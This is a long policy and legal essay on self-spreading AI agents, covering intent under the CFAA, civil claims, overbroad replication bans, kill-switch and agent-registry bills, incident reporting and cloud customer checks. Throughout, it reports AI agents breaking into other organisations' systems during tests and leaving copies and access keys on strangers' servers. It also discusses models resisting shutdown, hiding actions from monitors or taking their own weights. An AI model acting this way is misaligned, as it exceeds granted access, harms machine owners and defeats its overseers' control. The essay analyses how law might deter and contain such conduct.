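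Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. A person who causes such an act is treated as having done it. The maximum sentence is ten years. Someone like Morris, who wanted his program to do no harm, could be guilty if he realised it might slow machines down and unreasonably took the risk. But section 3, like section 1, applies only if the defendant *knows* the act is unauthorised.

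### Whose intention counts

If a person tells an agent to break into a company's computers, the person's intention is enough to meet the law's requirement of intent, and Alston & Bird expect courts to treat the agent as a tool. Cases with vague instructions are harder to decide. A manager might tell an agent to finish a report tonight, whatever it takes, and the agent might log in to a supplier's server with a password it found. Alston & Bird think the outcome could depend on whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable consequence of the instructions.

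Holding a manager liable for a login they should have foreseen but didn't would stretch the word "intentionally". In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in some of the offences, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The Second Circuit quoted this passage in Morris's case. The manager's failure to foresee the login is the kind of carelessness the committee wanted to exclude.

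Prosecutors might instead rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. The Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) requires the defendant to believe that the fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that cancelled its tests after an engineer warned that agents were leaving their own machines might meet this test, but a company that had never thought of running tests would not. It is also uncertain how far the doctrine helps with the CFAA's access offences, because it substitutes for knowledge and these offences require intention.

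In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during security tests, which made this question urgent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessness under subsection (a)(5)(B) if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The paper relies partly on Morris's case, because his worm spread without further direction from him. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which car owners alleged that a remote software update had caused unintended damage. The court found that the owners had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires.

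Neither case covers a laboratory whose model enters machines the laboratory did not intend it to enter. Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche intended its update to reach the cars. In both cases, the dispute was about unintended damage. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. A laboratory that sets a model to attack test machines intends it to enter only those machines, with their owner's permission. If someone shoots at one person and hits another, the law can transfer the intention from the first victim to the second, but this laboratory has no criminal intention to transfer.

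Alston & Bird also think it would be difficult to prove the required intent when an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. The exceptions are cases where the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent excessive permissions. When they wrote, at the end of July, no court had decided a criminal CFAA case about autonomous hacking by an agent.

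Evidence from earlier incidents could make it easier to argue that a company intended an intrusion. Suppose a company knows that its agent enters a stranger's server about once in 10,000 tasks, and it then runs 50,000 tasks. The chance of at least one intrusion is more than 99%, and criminal law sometimes treats a result that a person knows is practically certain as intended. Courts are still likely to hesitate. A construction company may be practically certain that somebody will get hurt on one of its sites in the next ten years, but people wouldn't ordinarily say it intended the injury.

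Daniel Gervais and John Nay take a different approach in a Stanford white paper about what they call the "phantom agent", a system whose actions have legal effects although it isn't a legal person. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, explain the argument. Courts already infer intention from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so they could also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five things:

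- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal in spite of obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- where somebody deployed it, including whether the setting was high-risk.

An agent that found its own way on to a hundred servers would score highly on the first two factors. But the first factor is poorly suited to criminal cases, because the further an agent goes beyond its instructions, the more intentional its conduct looks under this test and the weaker the evidence that any human intended it. When a corporation commits a crime, there is normally an employee whose intention the court can attribute to it. The proposal is more convincing for civil cases, which are mainly about who should pay. Lee and colleagues present it as a framework for civil litigation and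 note that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

### Suing instead of prosecuting

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA can sue under the Act, usually if the loss comes to at least $5,000 within a year. This helps against a person who deliberately released an agent, but the problem of intention remains because the claimant still has to prove a violation. The same subsection rules out claims for the negligent design of software, which is the claim that a victim of an unintended spread would want to bring.

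A claimant can win a negligence case without proving intention. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The incidents of July 2026 make it harder for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen its agent leaving a test environment. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against an allegation of recklessness. It would also help against a negligence claim. If companies take this advice, the threat of being sued will already have made them more careful.

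California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the law does not create strict liability (liability without fault), and that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was partly to blame.

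The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Lee and colleagues discuss, a court allowed several claims about a chatbot's design to proceed without first deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. But that case was about the death of a 14-year-old. When an agent installs itself on a company's servers, the company usually loses staff time and business, and many American courts don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The company would have a stronger claim if the agent had destroyed equipment, and perhaps if it had corrupted data.

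Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with somebody's movable property, looks like a closer fit because an intruding agent uses somebody else's machine. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. An agent that slowed a server down would meet this test, but one that used a little spare capacity at night might not. The claimant also has to show that the interference was intentional, so there may again be nobody to sue if an agent spread unexpectedly.

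Expanding this tort would also create problems. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that server operators need legal backing to fend off hostile attacks, but tend to claim too much once they have it. If every website could make its restrictions legally binding, people would risk liability for visiting a site without first checking whether they were allowed to.

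Contract claims avoid most of these problems, because a company can breach its contract without intending to. After hiQ won its appeal under the CFAA, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on the conduct. The Ninth Circuit also noted that its August ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. Amazon has since blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and Constantin reports that the message users see mentions the conditions they agreed to.

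However, a contract binds only the people who made it. The second cloud provider, where the coding agent opened an account, could enforce its terms against the firm if the agent had the power to accept them on the firm's behalf. The owner of a server that the agent broke into has no contract with the firm. Terms therefore protect companies that sell services to the public more than they protect strangers whose machines an agent enters without permission.

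All of these claims also need a defendant whom the victim can find and who can pay. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the activity themselves. A student who releases an agent from a borrowed account may be impossible to trace or unable to pay. Opponents of a new offence can fairly reply that a prosecutor would have the same trouble finding the student.

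### What remains uncovered

The company whose agent learned to leave spare copies wherever it could log in would probably have committed no offence under the CFAA or the British Act, because neither the company nor its customer intended the access. The owner of a server the agent entered might have a negligence claim, but would have to notice the copy, trace it and prove a kind of loss that negligence law covers.

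Some opponents of a new offence would accept this result, because criminal law generally doesn't punish people for accidents they had no reason to expect. The result is harder to defend if the company suspected what would happen and ran the agent anyway. The law could cover that case with an offence of recklessly running a system that enters other people's computers without permission. Anyone who proposes this accepts that existing law is not quite enough, but the offence would not have to mention copying, because the same gap exists when an agent breaks in and reads the payroll without copying itself.

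Little in the CFAA applies to a system built to spread before somebody releases it, either. The law of attempt, as explained above, doesn't fit someone who has no plan to release the system, and the Act's trafficking offence covers passwords and similar information, not programs. A student who publishes a working self-installing agent hasn't accessed anyone's computer. If a stranger releases it, the stranger commits the offence, and the student is an accomplice only if the student meant to help. Only laws on hacking tools, which some countries have, might apply before release.

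Morris's worm did its damage within days. Administrators then removed it, and a court convicted its author. Supporters of a ban fear that an agent's copies could survive a clean-up. If they did, a conviction would do little for the owners of the machines on which the copies were still running.

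## The case that a ban would be too broad

Supporters of a ban want the law to act before an agent's copies are out of reach. Critics answer that a law acting this early has to describe a kind of software, and that most of the software fitting the description is harmless. A worried legislator might write, for example:

> No person shall develop, possess or deploy an AI system that is able to copy itself, start other agents, or maintain a persistent presence on any computer, service or API.

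This sentence is invented, but its wording is plausible. The Beijing declaration is about systems "able to" copy themselves, the Sanders–Casar bill restricts possession as well as deployment, and "persistent presence" is a common security term.

### What companies do every day

Many companies use a program called Kubernetes to run software on groups of machines. Its official term for a running copy is "replica". An engineer sets the number of replicas in a settings file, and Kubernetes replaces any that fail. With automatic scaling, it also adds replicas when the workload grows. An agent with permission to edit that file can copy itself by increasing the number of replicas.

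Backups are copies too, although they don't run until somebody restores them. With failover, a standby instance takes over the whole job when the original stops. Customers pay for failover because it does this, but taking over the whole job is also the test that distinguishes self-replication from spawning.

IT departments install security programs on thousands of laptops from a central server. These programs start whenever the laptop does, and many resist removal so that malware can't switch them off. If the maker adds a language model that investigates alerts, the program becomes an agent with a persistent presence on every machine in the company. An agent can also have a persistent presence on a service, for example if it registers with an airline to book its user's flight and keeps the password so that it can check in later.

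Adding "without explicit human approval", as the declarations do, helps less than it seems to. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents and each starts 30 helpers a day. If a person spent 20 seconds approving each helper, each day's 6,000 approvals would take about 33 hours, so people would click "yes" without reading. Supporters can reply that a person could approve in advance, for instance by allowing up to ten machines until Friday. That is sensible, but the law would have to make clear that such approval counts.

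A better change is to forbid only activity without the system owner's permission. The scaling, the standby instance and the security program would then be lawful, and so would the airline account unless the airline refuses agents. Most supporters would probably accept this, since they are worried about unauthorised spread.

A ban that applies only when the owner of a machine hasn't consented would miss some risky cases. If somebody moves an agent to a decentralised network like the one Moltbunker advertises, the hosts have agreed to take it, so there is no breach, even though nobody may be able to switch the agent off. Owners may also consent carelessly, since a software maker could hide permission to install further agents on page 30 of its terms. A drafter might therefore require consent that specifically mentions agents.

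### AI already in use and the Sanders–Casar bill

The most detailed criticism of an actual bill concerns self-improvement, but a ban on copying could be too broad in the same way. In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw the models that leading AI companies develop today. As he quotes it, the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including deploying it inside a company.

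The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Schlangen points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can do both, and the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted contains those statements.

A court wouldn't treat a press release as a definition, so the argument has to rest on the bill's own wording. It holds for hacking, because one trait is enough for the bill to cover a model, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The argument about research is weaker, because "automate" could mean doing the whole job without people. Casar's description in the same release, AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", suggests this narrower meaning.

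"Greatly accelerate" is harder to pin down. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics objected to heavy redactions in the published study and thought Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power might explain the improvement. If specialists disagree about this, a developer could hardly be sure whether it was within the law.

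Another trait, which Roll Call describes as the capacity of a system to "modify its own functions", might cover much simpler software. A spam filter that retrains itself every night arguably does this, as does an OpenClaw agent that edits its own instructions. It is unclear whether either change "could lead to" superintelligence.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. Courts usually require proof that the defendant acted knowingly when a serious criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, but they would have no reason to do so if this one covers recklessness.

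The sponsors could answer that they want to stop today's strongest models. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and the Los Angeles Times reports support from employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the release also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban on possessing a model that has them. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. Schlangen therefore seems right about the strongest models, though his evidence doesn't show that the bill would ban AI in general.

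Reason and Roll Call together name five of the six traits, and none of the five is self-replication. If a later bill added "the capacity to copy itself" to the list, that bill would cover any model that is good at setting up servers. This could matter soon. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill are in committee and that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Casar wants the new Congress to pass a "skinny bill" on self-improvement and has pointed to the existing bill as a guide to how the new one would work.

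The Hyperdimensional essay suggests a way to narrow such rules. Its author fears policies that treat the longstanding practice of using AI to improve AI as a disease, but he supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A law on copying could likewise forbid copies that no responsible person can stop. It would apply even when a host had willingly let the copy run, a case that a rule based on permission misses. But a court would have to decide how much control is enough, and the clearest evidence would come only after someone had tried and failed to stop a copy.

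### Research that has to build spreading agents

Air and colleagues had to build an agent that could copy itself in order to find out whether models could do it. Anthropic's worm experiment also required building such an agent. The legislator's wording would make both teams criminals, and would bar a company from possessing such an agent to test its security product.

A ban might also prohibit work that Congress asks for in other legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would set up federal testing of advanced AI. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the resulting report to Congress must cover self-replication capabilities. Rep. Sherman's research bill could conflict with a ban in the same way.

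Security researchers have disputed similar wording before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about forty countries, added controls on tools for creating and delivering "intrusion software". The definition covered software "specially designed" to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. When the US government proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of export licences just to share information about security holes, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected. The government did not adopt the proposal, and in 2017 the member countries added exceptions for reporting security holes and responding to attacks.

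A supporter of the ban could reply that research is a common excuse. Morris said he released his worm to demonstrate weak security, and several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. So a research exemption should depend on containment rather than motive. It could allow people to build and run agents that spread on machines whose owners have agreed, provided they first check that the agent can't reach any other machines.

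The exemption's terms would decide whom it protects. If the law required actual isolation, a laboratory that wrongly believed its test environment was offline, as Anthropic did, would lose the exemption. If a sincere belief were enough, the law would excuse a laboratory that had never checked. Requiring reasonable checks seems the best compromise, though some accidental escapes would then go unpunished. Requiring complete isolation would also rule out tests on a company's live network, even with the company's consent, and defenders may learn most from those tests.

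Some critics also fear that governments will end up criminalising AI research itself. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, from January 2026, attacks proposals to do that and to ban unsupervised possession of more than eight advanced processors. A rule against installing agents on strangers' computers is much narrower. But the word "develop" in the legislator's sentence brings the rule closer to a ban on research, because researchers could break it without running anything outside their own laboratory.

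### Publishing a model that anyone can modify

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with them and can't take them back. The Senate's risk-evaluation bill would regulate publication itself, because its definition of "deploy" includes releasing open-source systems, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on possession could go further and reach a hobbyist who downloaded a capable model last year and still has it.

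Open-source developers raised a similar objection to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. An early version required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which nobody can do with copies on other people's machines. The bill's sponsor narrowed the requirement to models under the developer's control. This was fair to developers, but it excluded the copies that are hardest to stop.

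The publisher of a general coding model shouldn't be treated as a criminal because a stranger later adds a scaffold that spreads. The best counterargument is that a developer who can't recall a model has more reason to be careful before publishing it, which is a good argument for testing but not for criminal liability. A primary-purpose test would protect this publisher while still covering someone who publishes a scaffold written mainly to install itself on other people's machines. However, it would also protect a publisher who knows its general model is excellent at breaking into computers and doesn't care.

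Lawmakers sometimes protect smaller developers with a threshold based on computing power. The risk-evaluation bill uses 10^26 training operations, and Landes gives 10^25 as the trigger for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of one that replicated in Air and colleagues' experiments, would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, reported using 36 trillion. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the model would fall below both thresholds. A threshold is therefore a poor way to narrow a ban on copying.

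### Vague words and protected speech

In the United States, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of the crime rather than from what the defendant had done. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would require judges to make a prediction about something nobody has seen. The bill's list of six traits reduces this problem if the ban covers only those traits.

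The phrase "designed to" has held up better in court. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village's rule that sellers needed a licence for items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reading "designed" to mean the features a manufacturer gives an item, and added that a knowledge requirement can make a law less vague. A jury could examine the features of a self-installing scaffold much as it could those of a pipe, but a model's weights have no such features, so a drafter would do well to combine "designed to" with a knowledge requirement. Prosecutors would then lose cases against people who suspected what a system was for but never made sure.

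Critics also argue that punishing people for writing code punishes speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court agreed that code is protected, but still upheld an order barring the magazine publisher Eric Corley from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what code *does* if the restriction doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

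Much of an agent is plain English, so a file that contains the instruction "copy yourself to every machine you can reach" could be part of a working agent, a lecture handout or a short story. A law against possessing such a file would be very hard to defend in court, but a law against running the agent on other people's computers would be much easier to defend because it applies to the act, whatever the file says.

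Supporters of a ban also have a reason to prefer the narrower law. A court can strike down a statute that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the defendant's own conduct was not protected. Someone who had released a spreading agent could therefore escape conviction because the ban was badly drafted. A law that did not cover merely writing or possessing such an agent would avoid most of this risk, but the police would have to wait until the author supplied or ran it.

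### People who would ignore the ban

Critics argue that a ban would mainly burden the people who obey it, because someone who wants an agent to spread through strangers' computers is already willing to break the law. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a related argument, that prohibition would drive research underground or into the hands of less trustworthy states. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

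These arguments are about giving up advanced AI, which is valuable, so they are much weaker against a narrow ban than against a pause. A company that agrees not to install agents on strangers' servers gives up very little, and its rivals gain little by refusing. Amodei himself proposes legal limits, including a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

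The remaining problem is that many people could each release a copy. At the invented rates used earlier (0.2 new copies and 0.1 removals per copy per day), a single released copy and its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out. If ten people each release one, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is 99.9%. A ban that deters six of the ten lowers this only to 94%. If defenders also raise the removal rate to 0.18, each release has a 90% chance of dying out, and the chance that at least one of the remaining four keeps spreading falls to 34%.

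A ban that only deters people may achieve little when a single violation is enough to cause the harm. Its drafters could protect hosts that remove an apparently unauthorised agent in good faith, but some lawful customers would then lose their service by mistake and have no claim against the host.

### Redrafting the sentence

The legislator's sentence could become something like this, which is an illustration and not a proposal from any source:

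> A person commits an offence if they (a) run an agent that starts a working agent, or leaves a means of access, on a computer or service without its owner's permission, knowing that it will do so or consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will; or (b) supply a system whose primary purpose is to do this, knowing that purpose. Paragraph (b) does not apply to a system supplied for tests on computers whose owners have agreed, if the supplier has taken reasonable steps to confine it to those computers.

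Paragraph (a) includes recklessness so that it covers a company that suspected its agent was spreading and ran it anyway. Paragraph (b) requires knowledge because supplying a tool contributes less directly to the harm. Neither paragraph needs to mention copying.

| Practice | Original sentence | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scaling, backups and failover on a firm's own machines | Banned | Allowed |
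| Starting a sub-agent for one task | Banned | Allowed |
| Security agent installed across a company's laptops | Banned | Allowed |
| Agent that opens an airline account for its user | Banned | Allowed, unless the airline refuses agents |
| Replication test on isolated machines | Banned | Allowed |
| Publishing a general coding model that could spread | Banned | Allowed |
| Selling a self-installing scaffold without a model | Arguably allowed, as it can't spread alone | Banned |
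| Running an agent despite strong signs that it enters strangers' servers | Banned | Banned once it enters one |
| Moving an agent to a willing host that nobody can shut down | Banned | Allowed |

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court left open whether a user's permission is enough when a website refuses the agent, and the airline's entry depends on the answer. To avoid making customers criminals, a legislature could exclude accounts that an agent opens at its user's request on a service open to the public.

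A host who willingly runs the agent is harder to deal with. Removing the ban's wording about permission would cover that case, but it would also ban every firm's standby instance again. A legislature could instead regulate hosts rather than agents, by requiring anyone who rents out machines to be able to shut down what runs on them.

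## The case for duties on developers and hosts

A duty to be able to shut down rented machines would cover the willing host, which the redrafted ban does not. It would also avoid some of a ban's difficulties, because a regulator can check that a company has a working off switch without proving what anyone intended or deciding whether BobClaw's second instance is a copy. The companies that train, run and host agents also have money to lose and can prepare before anything goes wrong.

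Some politicians prefer such duties to limits on AI development. In October 2026, Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, rejected a slowdown but supported a compulsory "kill switch", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. A legislature could also ban people from releasing spreading agents and impose duties on the companies in a position to stop them.

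### The ability to shut a model down

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, applies to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices;
- it offers the system to others, for example through an API;
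- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off all its users or one suspicious account, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

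The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding what it can do or has done from a monitoring system. The term also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

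The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court in Washington. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

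Copying is not one of the triggers. The closest is an example of loss of control in which a model gains access to its own weights without authorisation. This would cover a model that stole its own weights file, but it is less clear whether it would cover the agent that left spare copies in other departments. Its developer intended it to finish computing jobs and would have objected only to the means. The department might still act if the agent had hidden the copies from a monitoring system.

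An incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would remove this ambiguity.

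Supporters argue that the bill fills a gap. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a powerful model that has escaped human control. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies, not the government, to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill would leave the switch with the company and give officials no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu, a Turkish news agency. But the department could still order the company to use the switch without asking a court first, and Kennedy probably dislikes that power.

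Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. His objection is a good one for agents that spread, because somebody has to notice the agent before a company can use the switch, and the switch works only on machines that company controls.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If that fails, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth most senior post and will have the majority. Experts have not expected much from such laws. Researchers questioned 24 American specialists about 11 types of measure in early 2025 for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, and the specialists doubted that most were feasible or desirable. That was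 more than a year before the break-ins that changed the mood in Congress.

### Finding agents and establishing whose they are

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would help organisations notice agents on their own networks. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, to develop standards for four tasks. According to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these are keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring what it does, and allowing or revoking its access at any time. NIST would have a year to write the standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary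 for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them when buying and using agents.

An inventory makes an unlisted agent stand out. If the software firm from the earlier example had listed the agents on its ten permitted machines, the helper on machine eleven would have shown up on the network as unlisted. The inventory would not have revealed the access key that the agent left on the customer's server, because a key is not an agent. Finding the key would have required an ordinary review of who can log in.

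Infoblox, a network company that supports the bill, wants agents to be discoverable through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Verifying an agent's identity usually relies on cryptography. The operator gives the agent a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which a server can use to check that a message came from a holder of the secret key. But a copy of the agent that also has the secret key will pass the same check. To tell the copy from the original, the operator would have to tie the key to one machine or issue keys that soon expire.

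Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require registration for some agents. Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, describes it as mainly about shopping and similar activities. Large online platforms would have to admit agents that users have chosen, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and NIST would identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

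One duty in the draft directly affects spawning. An agent could not delegate its authority to another agent without the user's express and revocable permission (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). A shopping agent would need permission before letting a helper agent buy something, but it might not need permission for a helper that only compared prices, since that helper would have no authority to act for the user.

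The draft would also require real-time records of what agents do. Goodman, a law professor, doubts that current technology can produce a reliable account of why an agent did something. She adds that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. A simpler record of which agent started which would still be useful, because an investigator could follow it from a helper agent back to the user.

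Removing a provider from the register would block its agents from the platforms' official interfaces but would not stop them from running. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill does not address agents that operate a user's own browser, as Perplexity's assistant does. Someone who builds an agent to spread would not register it. The register is therefore useful mainly for recognising legitimate agents, and a host would still have to decide how to treat unregistered ones.

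### Reporting a loss of control

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can comply with the AI Act's requirement.

| Rule | Reportable event closest to an agent's escape | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
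|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury; deception that subverts the developer's controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, including a model's removal of its own weights | 5 days for a first report | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty |
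| AI Kill Switch Act | Unauthorised access by a model to its own weights | 15 days | In committee |

The European code comes closest to naming the conduct. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-replication as one way this could happen. They must also protect their models' weights against theft by the models themselves. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

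New York's definition of a reportable incident has become narrower. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included the "escape" of a model's weights, if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's wording, under which an escape that injures nobody may not be reportable. The earlier version would have been more useful against spreading agents, because it required a report while there was still time to act on it.

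SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get round their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Covering internal use is sensible because models often have more access inside a laboratory than customers would give them. The American kill-switch bill, by contrast, applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

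Reports could help stop an agent if they included details hosts could search for, such as the accounts it had opened, the addresses it had contacted and the keys it was using. But the reports go to governments, and neither state law requires a developer to warn hosts. A 15-day deadline is also slow, since it would allow about two doublings at the rates in the earlier growth calculation. A short warning to hosts within a day, followed by a full report, would work better against a spreading agent.

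Congress might override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

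### Checking who rents the machines

Banks have to check who their customers are, and a government could require the same of companies that rent out servers. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records the rule as proposed but not enacted.

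Such a check would stop an agent that signed up under an invented name, unless it could forge the documents or pay a person to lend it an identity. It would not stop BobClaw, because the account belonged to Alice, a real customer. For the coding agent that opened an account with the firm's card, the check would help only if the host contacted the firm to confirm the order.

A rule that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 does require checks, but for a different purpose. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round American restrictions on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have parent companies, in China or certain other countries. National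 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that this is about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Kimi K3 can run on eight B300s, which are far below that threshold even though each is several times as powerful as an H100. Smaller models need much less computing power. An agent using a stolen American account would also pass a nationality check.

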